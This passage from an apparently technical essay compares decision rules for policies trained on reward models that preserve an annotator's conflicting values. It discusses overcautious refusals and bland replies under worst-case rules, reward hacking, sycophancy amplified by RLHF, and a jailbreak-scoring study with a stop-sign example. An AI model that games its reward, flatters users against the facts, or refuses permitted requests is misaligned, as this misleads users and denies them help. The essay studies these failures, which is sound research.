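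The remaining worry is that the agent's behaviour might become complete even if its preferences don't, which *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls trammelling. Once the agent has picked a plan, an observer can often describe its behaviour with one utility function. If it picks two kind replies, for instance, a weighted sum would make the same choice if kindness had a weight above 10/11. The post compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay and water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will stop, but it could have gone to the water instead. The post also includes a proof that, for options the agent did not foresee, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far the agent's preferences can become complete in practice.

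This reply is good enough if the developer left the options unranked to avoid attributing a ranking to the annotator, since an arbitrary choice among acceptable plans doesn't attribute one. It is not good enough if she wanted each friend's letter to stay undecided until someone considered it. A policy that picks one plan at the start and follows it for every letter has already decided them all, even though its preferences are still incomplete.

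## How does a policy act on a reward that keeps the conflict?

A conflict-preserving reward records a reply's value under each of the annotator's frames, but it doesn't determine which reply the friend receives. To train a policy, a developer must also supply a decision rule, and different sensible rules can produce different letters from the same reward.

### One conflict under several rules

In the novel example, warm praise scores 10 under kindness and 0 under candour, gentle criticism scores 1 under both, and the blunt verdict scores 0 under kindness and 0.5 under candour. The annotator judges by kindness in 60 per cent of cases.

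| Rule | What the policy does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Picks the highest average value | Praise (6, against 1 and 0.2) |
| Pairwise majority | Picks the reply that beats each rival more than half the time | Praise (60 per cent against each) |
| Worst case | Picks the reply whose lowest value is highest | Gentle criticism (1, against 0 and 0) |
| Low quantile | Picks the highest score at, say, the 1 per cent point | Gentle criticism (1, against 0 and 0) |
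| Sampled frame | Draws a frame by its frequency, then picks that frame's favourite | Praise 60 per cent, gentle criticism 40 per cent |
| Unanimity | Discards a reply if another beats it under every frame | Discards only the blunt verdict |

Standard training also favours gentle criticism here, but only because the blunt draft raises its Borda count.

The rules rely on different information about the annotator. Multiplying every candour value by twenty reverses the order of the averages but does not change the worst-case rule's choice. Adding 2 to every candour value does not change expected utility's choice, but the worst-case rule then picks praise, whose lowest value is 2, over gentle criticism, whose lowest value is still 1. The worst-case rule therefore depends on whether a kindness value is lower than a candour value. Neither change affects pairwise majority, sampling or unanimity,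 which use only the order of the replies within each frame.

The quantile rule also has a threshold. Praise scores 0 at every quantile up to the 40 per cent point and 10 above it, so the policy gives gentle criticism if the developer uses the 30 per cent point and praise if the developer uses the median. At the 1 per cent quantile, a frame that governs 1.1 per cent of judgements can decide the outcome, but one that governs 0.9 per cent has no effect.

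A cautious developer still has to choose between rules. She could minimise the largest regret, which is the most that a reply falls short of the best reply under any one frame. Praise falls short by at most 1, under candour, but gentle criticism falls short by 9 under kindness. Under this rule the policy sends praise, even though the rule guards against a bad outcome just as the worst-case rule does.

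Pairwise majority may produce no winner if the annotator's preferences form a cycle. For such cases, the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) covers Nash learning from human feedback, a method for finding a policy that no rival policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. If each of three replies beats the next one two thirds of the time, that policy sends each of them a third of the time. In the novel example, it always sends praise. The survey includes a proof that, among methods that use only anonymous comparisons, this one has almost the smallest possible worst-case loss of average utility. The proof concerns a population of Bradley-Terry choosers, and applying it to one annotator would again require a common unit for her frames.

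Unanimity leaves two letters, praise and gentle criticism, so the policy needs another way to choose between them. One option is a default, which the policy sends unless another reply beats it under every frame. If the default is praise, the friend gets praise, and if it is gentle criticism or the blunt verdict, she gets gentle criticism. So whoever sets the default decides which letter she gets. The other option is to ask the user.

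### Averaging the rewards or mixing the policies

Expected utility and frame sampling both weight frames by their frequency, but they lead to different policies. Expected utility averages the frames' rewards before training, while frame sampling averages the frames' policies afterwards.

Write rₖ for the reward under frame k and wₖ for its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. By the earlier solution for the best policy, training on frame k alone, with reference policy π₀, gives

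πₖ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(rₖ(y)/β) / Zₖ.

Training on the averaged reward instead gives a policy proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(Σₖ wₖ · rₖ(y)/β).

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and the formula for πₖ gives exp(rₖ(y)/β) = Zₖ · πₖ(y)/π₀(y). Substituting this into the product cancels π₀, because the weights add up to 1, and leaves the Zₖ as constants. So

π_averaged(y) = [Πₖ πₖ(y)^(wₖ)] / C,

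where C makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the weighted geometric mean of the per-frame policies. Drawing a frame and then replying from its policy gives their weighted arithmetic mean,

π_mixed(y) = Σₖ wₖ · πₖ(y).

Suppose two frames are equally common and the policy can send a kind reply scored (1, 0), a candid reply scored (0, 1) or a compromise scored (0.8, 0.8). The reference policy sends all three equally often, and β is 0.1.

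| Reply | Kindness policy | Candour policy | Averaged reward | Sampled frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 88% | under 0.01% | 4.5% | 44% |
| Candid | under 0.01% | 88% | 4.5% | 44% |
| Compromise | 12% | 12% | 91% | 12% |

The compromise has an average reward of 0.8, and the other two replies have 0.5. With β at 0.1, that gap of 0.3 makes the compromise e³, or about 20, times as likely as either of them. Neither frame's own policy sends the compromise often, but it is the only reply that both give a reasonable chance. The candour policy almost never sends the kind reply and the kindness policy almost never sends the candid one, so the geometric mean is close to zero for both of those replies, as it is whenever one factor is close to zero.

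In this example, the mixture earns an average reward of only 0.54 under each frame, while the averaged policy earns 0.77. Someone who judged entirely by kindness, or entirely by candour, would therefore prefer the averaged policy.

That advantage depends on having a good compromise. If the compromise scores (0.4, 0.4) instead, the averaged policy sends it 16 per cent of the time and the mixture less than 1 per cent. The advantage also depends on the units. If the developer multiplies the original candour scores by twenty, the averaged policy sends the candid reply almost every time. The mixture still uses the kindness scores for half of its draws, so it sends the kind reply 44 per cent of the time, the candid reply 50 per cent and the compromise 6 per cent. A developer who doesn't trust her comparison between the frames therefore has a reason to mix them.

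The two policies are also compromises in different senses. *Counterfactually Guided Off-policy Transfer in Clinical Settings* (2020) includes a proof that the geometric mean, which results from averaging the rewards, minimises the weighted sum of the divergences KL(π ‖ πₖ). This divergence is large when π often sends something that πₖ almost never sends, so the geometric mean tends to avoid anything that either frame's policy almost never sends. The arithmetic mixture minimises the same sum with the two policies swapped, KL(πₖ ‖ π). That divergence is large when π rarely sends something that πₖ often sends, so the mixture leaves room for what either frame's policy often sends.

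A developer can produce the averaged policy without training on the averaged reward. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one language model for each objective and combined the models' predictions during generation. At each step, their method picks the token (a word or word fragment) with the highest product of the models' probabilities, each raised to the power of its objective's weight. Picking one token at a time only approximates the best complete reply, but the developer can change the objectives' weights without retraining.

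They compared this with averaging the models' internal parameters, which takes less compute to run because it leaves a single model. When they balanced three objectives equally, their method earned 12.8 per cent more reward overall. They also proved that the best policy's parameters need not lie anywhere between those of the separate models. *LEMUR* (2026) reports a similar failure in a simulated control task. Two artificial teachers weighted a pair of objectives 60 to 40 and 40 to 60, and interpolating between the policies trained for each teacher didn't give adequate results for both. These experiments used separate objectives or teachers, but the mathematics would be the same for two frames of one annotator.

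### A random reward does not give a random policy

A developer who draws a frame at random for each training example and rewards the policy by that frame gets the mixture only if the policy's input identifies the frame. Otherwise, training maximizes the average reward across frames, and the policy ends up with the geometric mean. Sampling scores from a distributional reward model during training has the same effect, because the objective depends only on their mean.

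She could include the frame in the policy's input and sample a frame each time someone uses the policy. Or she could train a separate language model on each reward function, as Halpern and colleagues propose for disagreement between people. For one annotator, that would mean training a kind model and a candid model and having the system choose between them at random.

Further training can undo such a mixture. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) analyses a toy model that mixes several fixed policies, in which training on one reward changes only how often the model uses each. The share of every policy that earns less reward than the best shrinks towards zero. If two policies tie for best, the one with the larger initial share keeps gaining relative to the other.

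Suppose the kind and candid policies earn the same on a later reward, perhaps one for clear writing, and a third policy earns less. If the kind policy starts with a slightly larger share, its lead grows, even though the new reward has nothing to do with kindness. A penalty for departing from a reference policy would resist this drift, but the toy model has none. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a broader tendency, preference collapse, in which strong optimisation narrows a policy's behaviour even when the reward supports a wider range of replies.

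### How the policy becomes erratic

A policy behaves erratically when its verdict changes without a relevant difference between the situations. The simplest cause is drawing a new frame on every turn. Suppose the user asks for a letter and then sends four follow-up questions about the chapter. If the policy draws frames at the annotator's frequencies, it stays in one frame for all five turns only about 9 per cent of the time. In the other conversations, it might praise the dialogue in its first answer and call it lifeless in its third.

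Drawing the frame once per conversation removes these reversals, but two users with the same request can still get opposite advice. A user can also start new conversations until she gets the frame she wants. A user hoping for praise will get it within three attempts 94 per cent of the time. This matters more when one frame is permissive about a dangerous request. If that frame is drawn 5 per cent of the time, a user who tries twenty times has a 64 per cent chance of getting it at least once. She could not exploit retries this way if the policy averaged the rewards or used the worst case.

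Wording can also select a frame. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, models a language model that learned from several reward functions as if it maximised

R(s, a) = Σₖ wₖ(s) · Rₖ(s, a),

where s is the text so far, a is the next piece of text, and the weights depend on s. Xu has different kinds of task in mind, such as mathematics and safety, but the weights could equally belong to one annotator's frames.

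Suppose the policy can send only the kind reply (1, 0) or the candid reply (0, 1), and that kindness has a weight of 0.55 when the prompt says "my friend's chapter" but 0.45 when it says "a chapter by a friend". With β = 0.1, changing from the first wording to the second lowers the chance of a kind reply from 73 to 27 per cent. With β = 0.01, the chance falls from almost 100 per cent to almost zero. If the compromise scored (0.8, 0.8) is also available, a policy with β = 0.1 sends it about 90 per cent of the time for both wordings. A shift in weights is therefore most disruptive when the policy has no good reply between the extremes. The shift would be appropriate if the wording conveyed a relevant fact, such as that the friend had asked for frank comments.

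Near ties cause a related problem. Xu proves that when two actions are equally good, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make one of them uniquely best, so a policy that always takes the best action may switch abruptly. A policy that had chosen evenly between two tied replies would then send one of them every time. Xu also proves that the best achievable reward changes only gradually, so a developer who watched the reward during training might see nothing unusual while the policy's behaviour changed sharply.

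Reducing a conflict to one score can create such ties. If the annotator is evenly torn between praise and gentle criticism, the two replies should get equal scores, and chance determines which one the policy favours. A policy with β = 0.1 would send praise 88 per cent of the time if she happened to pick it in 55 of 100 comparisons, but only 12 per cent of the time if she picked it in 45.

Xu's remedy is to reward the policy for remaining random, which puts a limit on how far its probabilities can move:

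change in policy ≤ (largest change in reward) / [2α(1 − γ)].

The left side is the largest change in the probability of any set of actions, α is the strength of the bonus, and γ sets how much later rewards count. If we treat a whole reply as one action, γ is zero. With α = 0.1, changing the rewards by 0.01 then moves the probabilities by at most 5 percentage points. When the reference policy gives every reply the same probability, the usual penalty β has the same effect as α. The limit assumes the frame weights stay fixed, so it doesn't cover a prompt whose wording changes them. Xu also accepts that the remedy can make outputs less decisive, because the policy keeps sending replies with slightly lower scores.

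### Avoiding contested answers and asking first

The same record of a conflict can make a policy safer if the developer uses it to avoid replies on which the frames disagree sharply. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose ranking answers by the 1 per cent quantile of their score distributions. An answer that is very helpful but harmful scores high by one standard and low by the other, so its 1 per cent quantile is low even if its average is high. An answer on which the standards agree has a quantile close to its average, so this ranking penalises it little.

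In the earlier example with normal distributions, gentle criticism wins at any quantile below about the 37 per cent point, so the result doesn't depend on the developer's exact choice of 1 per cent. Siththaranjan and colleagues also encourage developers to read the answers with the widest distributions, which could reveal a problem before anyone uses the policy.

Worst-case choice is also stable against changes in the annotator's mood while labelling. The policy sends gentle criticism whether kindness governs 60 per cent or 40 per cent of her judgements.

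A policy can avoid guessing by asking the user first, but not every decision rule leads it to ask. Suppose that asking takes up some of the user's time, which lowers utility by 0.2, and that her answer shows which frame to use for the letter. The policy then sends praise, worth 10, if she chooses kindness, and gentle criticism, worth 1, if she doesn't. If she chooses kindness 60 per cent of the time, asking is worth 6.4 − 0.2 = 6.2 on average. Sending praise without asking is worth 6, so a policy that maximises expected utility asks.

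A worst-case policy doesn't ask a question first, because the lowest value it might get after asking is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, while sending gentle criticism immediately guarantees 1. Under unanimity, asking is worth (9.8, 0.8) and becomes a third unranked option, so the developer has to add a separate instruction to ask, as in the assistance game.

Wang discusses two ways an AI system could act after recognising a hard choice. It could hand the choice to a person or pick at random. He warns that a self-driving car may face many hard choices in quick succession, and that handing them all to the driver would defeat the car's purpose and could be dangerous. Picking at random is faster, uses fewer resources and is perhaps fairer, but he thinks it unsuitable for some serious choices. It also weakens the link between the system's internal state and its actions, which makes the system harder to hold accountable,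 if it should be held accountable at all. For a letter to a friend, asking the person adds little delay and seems reasonable.

The policy could also show the user both drafts, which would reveal a conflict that a single letter would hide. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* lists this among the ways to use a set of reward functions fitted to a population, along with writing a consensus statement, matching the user's stated preference and sampling. Showing both drafts works only when someone is there to choose, so a policy carrying out a long task alone must still act on one of them.

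### What caution costs

The drawbacks of caution follow from the rules themselves, though they may not be common in practice. One is that the policy can choose a bland reply. Suppose gentle criticism is unavailable and the policy can send praise, the blunt verdict or a note saying only that the chapter has arrived. If the note is worth 0.1 under each frame, a policy using the worst-case rule sends it, because praise and the blunt verdict are each worth 0 under one frame. The friend learns nothing about her chapter, and the annotator would consider the note a poor reply by either standard.

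A cautious policy may also refuse requests that it should answer. For example, the annotator might value a useful medical reply at 0.9 in 98 per cent of her judgements and at −0.5 in the other 2 per cent. The reply's average is 0.87, but its 1 per cent quantile is −0.5, so a policy that ranks replies by that quantile prefers a refusal, which she always values at 0. The refusal may be right if the low judgements reflect a danger that she usually overlooks, but if they are slips, it withholds useful information. A distributional reward model fitted to her comparisons can't distinguish the two, so the policy refuses in both cases.

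The worst-case rule can also let one frame decide every ranking, even though the rule is meant to protect both sides of the annotator's conflict. Subtracting 20 from every candour value in the novel example changes none of her choices within a frame, but it gives every reply its lowest value under candour. The policy then ranks the replies by candour alone, and kindness has no influence even when two replies have nearly equal candour values. The same would happen with a frame that governed only 1 per cent of her judgements, if its values were always the lowest.

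A policy can exploit errors in the estimated spread. Suppose that 1,000 replies all have a true mean of 1 and a true standard deviation of 2, but the reward model mistakenly gives ten of them a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimated 1 per cent quantile is then about −0.2 for those ten and −3.7 for the rest. If the reference policy sends all the replies equally often, the ten make up 1 per cent of its output. After training on the quantile, they make up about 25 per cent with β = 1 and nearly all of the output with β = 0.1. The trained policy would appear cautious when measured by its own reward, even though the replies it favours are as contested as the ones it avoids.

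Ordinary training also exploits errors in a reward model, but using the quantile adds a second estimate, the spread, and multiplies its errors by 2.33. Training several reward models on different samples would expose some of these errors, because the models would disagree about the spread, but it would not expose errors that all the models share. For example, if the annotator never judged a certain kind of reply under her second frame, every model could miss that the distribution for that kind of reply is wide.

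## Do experiments show safer or more erratic behaviour?

In some experiments, choices based on a reward model's scores were safer or more accurate when a cautious rule took the spread of those scores into account. Researchers have also trained policies on such rewards, but they mostly measured average quality, which can stay the same while a policy's answers become less consistent. The conflicts in these experiments were between labelling instructions, people or AI judges, so applying the results to one annotator's conflicts is an inference.

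### Scoring harmful answers

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a harmful answer from a model that would normally refuse. Many jailbreaks work by making a model's training to be helpful conflict with its training to be harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues took 187 such prompts from a collection published by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt in 2023. Each came with a safe answer from either ChatGPT or Claude and a harmful answer from the other. For example, when a prompt asks for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign, the safe answer declines and the harmful one begins the article.

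The researchers measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer higher, and how often it agreed with annotators about which of two answers to an ordinary prompt was more helpful. Some models learned from a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, with no labels showing which type each comparison was.

| Reward model | Training data | Score used | Prefers harmful answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
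|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | Both | 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

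The two distributional models had detected the mixture of standards, as their lower r² on the mixed data showed. But their mean scores favoured the harmful answer slightly more often than the standard model's scores did. The rate fell below the standard model's only under a risk-averse rule that used the spread of the scores. In the stop sign example, the mean-and-variance model gave the harmful article a higher mean than the refusal but also a larger variance, so the article's low quantile fell below the refusal's.

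With only 187 prompts, some of these differences could be due to chance. The standard model scored the harmful answer higher on 47 prompts, and the categorical model did so on 60 by its mean and 25 by its low quantile. If we treat the results as independent samples, the drop from 47 to 25 is about 2.9 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. The rise from 47 to 60 and the mean-and-variance model's drop from 47 to 38 are both within the range of chance. The evidence that caution beats standard training therefore comes mainly from the categorical model.

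Both cautious rules scored about two percentage points lower than the standard model on the helpfulness test. The test doesn't show how often those rules would favour a refusal over a useful answer when a request only sounds dangerous, which is the drawback one would expect from ranking by a low quantile.

Siththaranjan and colleagues scored existing answers and did not train a policy. They expected that a policy trained on a reward model that prefers a harmful answer would learn to give that answer. This is reasonable, but a policy in training also finds new answers, including some whose spread the reward model underestimates.

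The conflict was also unusually large and evenly split, because each standard applied to about half the comparisons. An annotator who notices a danger in only a few of her judgements would give the model much less evidence of it. Some of the spread may have come from inconsistent labelling. When GPT-3.5 relabelled comparisons by the same standard as the original annotators, it agreed with them only 63 per cent of the time.

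### Training a policy on the mean or the spread

Fang and colleagues trained policies using their Gaussian reward model, which they anchor with judgements of whether an answer is bad, normal or good. They trained their reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judge the same comparison, and then used each one to train a small language model on 20,000 prompts with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They scored each policy's answers to 500 other prompts with a larger reward model, which they treated as the true standard.

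Policies trained on the plain Gaussian model or on a Bradley-Terry model fitted to majority votes soon got worse by this standard, while those trained on the anchored models stayed stable. The researchers attribute the decline to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors. So adding a variance to the reward model was not enough to protect the policy.

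Fang and colleagues also compared two Bradley-Terry models, one trained on majority votes and the other on the share of annotators who preferred each answer. They describe only the first as degrading quickly. Recording a 60-40 split as 60-40 may therefore give some protection against this, even when each answer has a single score. A developer could likewise record how often one annotator preferred each answer across repeated judgments.

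In a separate test, the researchers generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. Ranking by a lower quantile selected answers that the larger model scored higher on average. In both tests, the larger model gave each answer a single score, so the results can't show whether the chosen answers were acceptable to people on both sides of a disagreement. The anchored models also had extra information from external judges, which may explain some of their advantage.

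Wang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter language model with their diffusion reward model and with two reward models that give a single score. The single-score models were ArmoRM, which learned from the same ratings as the diffusion model, and FsfairX, whose text encoder the diffusion model reuses. The two tests in the table rate answers to open-ended questions.

| Policy | Arena-Hard v2 | MT-Bench |
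|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 1.0 | 59.4 |
| Trained on ArmoRM | 1.0 | 71.5 |
| Trained on FsfairX | 1.3 | 73.6 |
| Trained on the diffusion model | 2.0 | 74.8 |

The diffusion model did best on both tests, but it led FsfairX by only 1.2 points on MT-Bench, while all three rewards improved the policy by at least 12. The lead is also weak evidence about the effects of preserving conflict, because Wang and colleagues describe using the mean of the sampled scores as the reward for standard RLHF. A policy trained on that mean gets the same reward for a contested answer as for an uncontested one with the same average. The result suggests that learning a distribution can give better averages.

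They did use the spread when choosing among existing answers. In one test, they ranked answers by the mean score minus 0.4 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, this would be roughly the 34 per cent quantile, much less cautious than the 1 per cent quantile in the jailbreak study. The rule chose slightly better answers in every setting. With three candidates, accuracy rose from 62.5 to 62.8 per cent on harmlessness prompts and from 68.2 to 68.6 per cent on helpfulness prompts.

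The spread was more useful for deciding when to abstain. As in the tests on mathematics and programming, discarding the 30 per cent of decisions whose scores overlapped most raised accuracy on the rest.

| Test | All decisions | Clearest 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, pairs | 80.8% | 88.1% |
| Harmlessness, pairs | 74.0% | 78.5% |
| Helpfulness, best of several | 65.7% | 72.2% |
| Harmlessness, best of several | 61.2% | 68.2% |

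These gains are at least ten times as large as those from the cautious ranking, but they depend on leaving 30 per cent of the decisions to someone else. They are consistent with the idea of asking the user when a reward model is divided. A model with a single score could also set aside the decisions where the scores are closest, so a direct comparison is needed to show how much the full distribution adds.

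### Skipping answers that divide the judges

Another way to handle disagreement is to stop the policy from learning from contested answers. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI judges that marked medical answers against a rubric. The policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If two judges' ratings of an answer differed by more than a threshold, the researchers replaced its reward with the average reward of the other answers, so training pushed the policy neither toward that answer nor away from it.

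On a five-point scale, the best threshold for medicine was a difference of 1.2. Suppose two judges rate the replies to the friend with the novel, one for kindness and one for candour. They give warm praise 5 and 1, gentle criticism 3 and 3, and the blunt verdict 1 and 2. The plain averages are 3, 3 and 1.5, so praise and gentle criticism tie. With the threshold, the scores for praise are discarded because they differ by 4, and its reward becomes 2.25, the average of the other two rewards. The policy learns to prefer gentle criticism to the blunt verdict and learns nothing from the praise.

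Using the lower of the two ratings as the reward would have a different effect. Praise would get 1, below the group's average of about 1.7, so training would make it less likely. Dropping the praise instead leaves the policy about as likely to give it as before. The same would be true of a harmful answer that one judge liked and the other rejected. Liu and colleagues warn that their filter could discard cases in which a single judge correctly spots a safety problem. If the judges disagreed on every answer to a prompt, the policy would learn nothing from that prompt, which is most likely to happen where an annotator's conflict is deepest.

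The table gives scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, for a four-billion-parameter policy.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.257 |
| Gemini alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, contested answers dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
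| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, contested answers dropped | 0.364 |

Averaging two judges' ratings produced a worse policy than training on the better judge alone. Dropping the answers the judges disagreed on improved results for both pairs of judges, and the best combination beat every policy trained on one judge by more than the reported uncertainty. GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the test grader, which could have favoured policies trained on its ratings, but the same combination came first when a judge from another model family regraded the answers.

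Other results make the size of the benefit uncertain. When the judges gave whole-number ratings instead of confidence-weighted ones, DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini together scored 0.295 with dropping, lower than either judge alone. The researchers also varied the threshold for Gemini and DeepSeek on 1,000 prompts.

| Share of answers dropped | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.314 |
| 2% | 0.273 |
| 5% | 0.330 |
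| 9% | 0.301 |
| 14% | 0.251 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a strict threshold removes too much of the training signal and a loose one removes too little of the disagreement. The claim about strict thresholds is plausible, since dropping 14 per cent left the policy slightly worse than before training. But dropping 2 per cent scored well below dropping nothing, even though a loose threshold should give nearly the same result as no threshold. Some of the variation probably comes from chance differences between training runs, which the HealthBench margins of error don't cover because they come from resampling the test prompts. On a set of science questions, where the researchers did repeat the training five times, the best combination scored 0.412 against 0.406 for the best single judge, but the difference was not statistically significant.

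Two AI judges with different strengths are also only loosely comparable to one person's two values. If Gemini and DeepSeek disagree about a medical answer, often one of them has made a mistake, and dropping the answer removes the error. But when the annotator's kind and candid verdicts on a letter disagree, she would defend both, and dropping the letter discards them.

### What optimisation does to a small tilt

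Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. It is erratic behaviour because the model's answer to a factual question changes with the user's opinion. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how training on human preferences can make sycophancy worse. The result covers any behaviour that the reward slightly favours, so it also applies to an annotator's slight preference for kindness.

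Let p be the chance that the reference policy shows some behaviour, such as agreeing with the user, on a given prompt. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over answers that show the behaviour, and m₀ the average over those that don't. As before, r is the reward and β is the price of departing from the reference policy. For the best policy,

change in the behaviour's rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / [p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀].

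Training therefore increases the behaviour exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. The size of the change also depends on how often the reference policy already showed the behaviour. In the example with a reward gap of 0.41 between praise and gentle criticism, training with β = 0.1 takes a reference policy that sends praise half the time to 98 per cent. It takes one that sends praise 1 per cent of the time to about 37 per cent.

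Even the direction of the change can depend on β. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers agree with a user's false belief, and the other half correct it. Every correction scores 0.5. Of the answers that agree, 99 in 100 score 0 and one scores 5. Corrections score higher on average, and training with β = 10 slightly lowers the rate of agreement, from 50 to 49 per cent. With β = 1, the rare high-scoring answer dominates m₁, and the rate rises to 60 per cent. A developer who tested only light training would wrongly expect further training to make the policy more truthful.

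Shapira and colleagues trace the tilt in the reward to the annotators' choices. If a Bradley-Terry model fits those choices, the average reward favours agreement when the average log-odds of choosing an agreeing answer over a correction are positive. Agreement can win most comparisons without meeting this condition, because a rare but nearly unanimous objection can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of comparison, and agreement wins 60 per cent of the time in nine of them and 1 per cent of the time in the tenth. Agreement wins 54 per cent overall, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the average reward favours correction.

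To see how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers used prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected her, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts.

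They then applied best-of-N selection. As N increased, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the other prompts. The researchers had measured this tilt on answers from a different language model, so the prediction carried over from one model to another. A policy trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the model it started from.

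Optimisation therefore pushed the same system in opposite directions on different prompts. Something similar could happen with an annotator who is equally torn about every letter. If she happened to favour praise in 55 per cent of her judgements about the novel and 45 per cent about a wedding speech, the policy in the earlier example of near ties would send praise 88 per cent of the time for the novel but only 12 per cent for the speech, a difference that neither her values nor the facts would explain.

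Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but didn't test, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, because she may favour answers that match her own mistaken belief. This matters for a reward model built from one person's judgements, since she will often be judging answers to her own questions.

They propose a remedy that subtracts a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief. When m₁ is greater than m₀, the penalty is β · log(m₁/m₀), which keeps the rate of agreement where it was before training. They prove that this changes the policy as little as possible, but they didn't train a policy with it. They note that Papadatos and Freedman had already reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

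The remedy requires knowing that the user is wrong. For the letter about the novel, a penalty on praise could keep the policy at the reference policy's balance between kindness and candour, but the annotator never chose that balance either.

### What average scores hide

A policy that compromises and one that swings between extremes can have the same average score. The diffusion reward model's results on RewardBench v2 give an idea of how much repeated draws from a distribution can vary. The version trained on rated answers was 56.5 per cent accurate with one sampled score per answer and 65.6 per cent accurate with the average of 32. The version trained on comparisons went from 64.4 to 65.7 per cent. A system that acted on single draws from the first version would make many mistakes that averaging removes. But these results are for the reward model's choices, and a policy trained on its average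 score may vary less.

A developer could test a policy directly by comparing its answers to the same prompt with its answers to reworded versions. Suppose one policy gives praise half the time whatever the wording. Another, like the policy in the earlier example, gives it 73 per cent of the time for "my friend's chapter" and 27 per cent of the time for "a chapter by a friend". If the two wordings are equally common, both policies give praise half the time overall, and an average score might not show the difference.

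| Policy | Two answers to the same wording differ | Answers to the two wordings differ |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the wording | 50% | 50% |
| Depends on the wording | 39% | 61% |

The second policy looks more consistent if the developer only repeats prompts, and only the last column shows that it depends on wording. The same comparison, made across sessions instead of wordings, distinguishes an annotator's frames from random picking. The developer would need to check that the rewording keeps every relevant fact.

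Experiments should also test prompts on which a policy's written principles conflict, since a policy can follow each principle reliably on its own and still be unpredictable when two of them apply. A fair test would pair each of these prompts with two similar ones, one for each principle alone. If the policy is consistent on those two and varies only when the principles conflict, the conflict is a likely cause.

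### An experiment with one annotator

None of these experiments trained a reward model or a policy on one person's repeated, conflicting judgements. Such an experiment would recruit several annotators and keep their data separate. Each annotator might judge the same 400 comparisons in four sessions, which would take about 27 hours at a minute per judgement. The researchers would then ask each annotator about the verdicts they had reversed, to separate unresolved conflicts from slips and changes of mind.

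Even 1,600 judgements are few for training a reward model, so the researchers would probably adapt one already trained on other people's data. The adapted model's scores would then partly reflect those people's disagreements. The researchers could measure this influence by also adapting the original model to an annotator who had settled how to weigh the same values.

The most useful experiments would change one thing at a time. They would train several policies from the same starting model, with the same penalty for departing from it, and repeat each run with different random seeds.

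| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Her majority verdict against the share of her verdicts, both with single scores | Whether recording the split helps without a distribution |
| The mean of a distribution against its low quantile | Whether using the spread changes the policy |
| The low quantile with real spreads against spreads shuffled between answers | Whether the spread identifies contested answers |
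| Training with her conflicts against training with an equal number of slips | Whether a conflict affects the policy differently from noise |

Shuffling the spreads is an important control, since a policy trained on a low quantile might give fewer harmful answers simply because any penalty on high scores weakens optimisation. If shuffled spreads reduced harm just as much, the reduction would not be due to the annotator's conflict.

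The annotator would then judge the policies' answers to new prompts under each of her frames, without knowing which policy wrote them. She would also mark answers too bland to be useful and refusals she thought unnecessary, because a policy could reduce harm by giving more of both. To test consistency, the researchers would repeat and reword each prompt. They would need about 165 prompts per policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in harmful answers from 25 to 13 per cent, roughly the difference in the jailbreak study. Detecting half that difference would take about four times as many.

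## Who should resolve the conflict: the model, the designer or the person?

Even a policy that did well in such an experiment would send each friend only one letter, and it would choose that letter by a rule that settles the annotator's conflict. We couldn't tell from its behaviour who was entitled to pick that rule. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) argue in *The self-unalignment problem* that alignment researchers already take very different positions, mostly unstated, on how to handle people whose own wants conflict.

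### A person as parts and a process

Kulveit and Hadshar treat alignment as a relation between an AI system and a person or group, and ask whether people are aligned with themselves. If being aligned with someone means doing what she wants, a person with conflicting wants may not be aligned with herself. In their toy model, a person has several parts with different goals, a model of the world that the parts share, and an aggregation process that turns what the parts want into actions.

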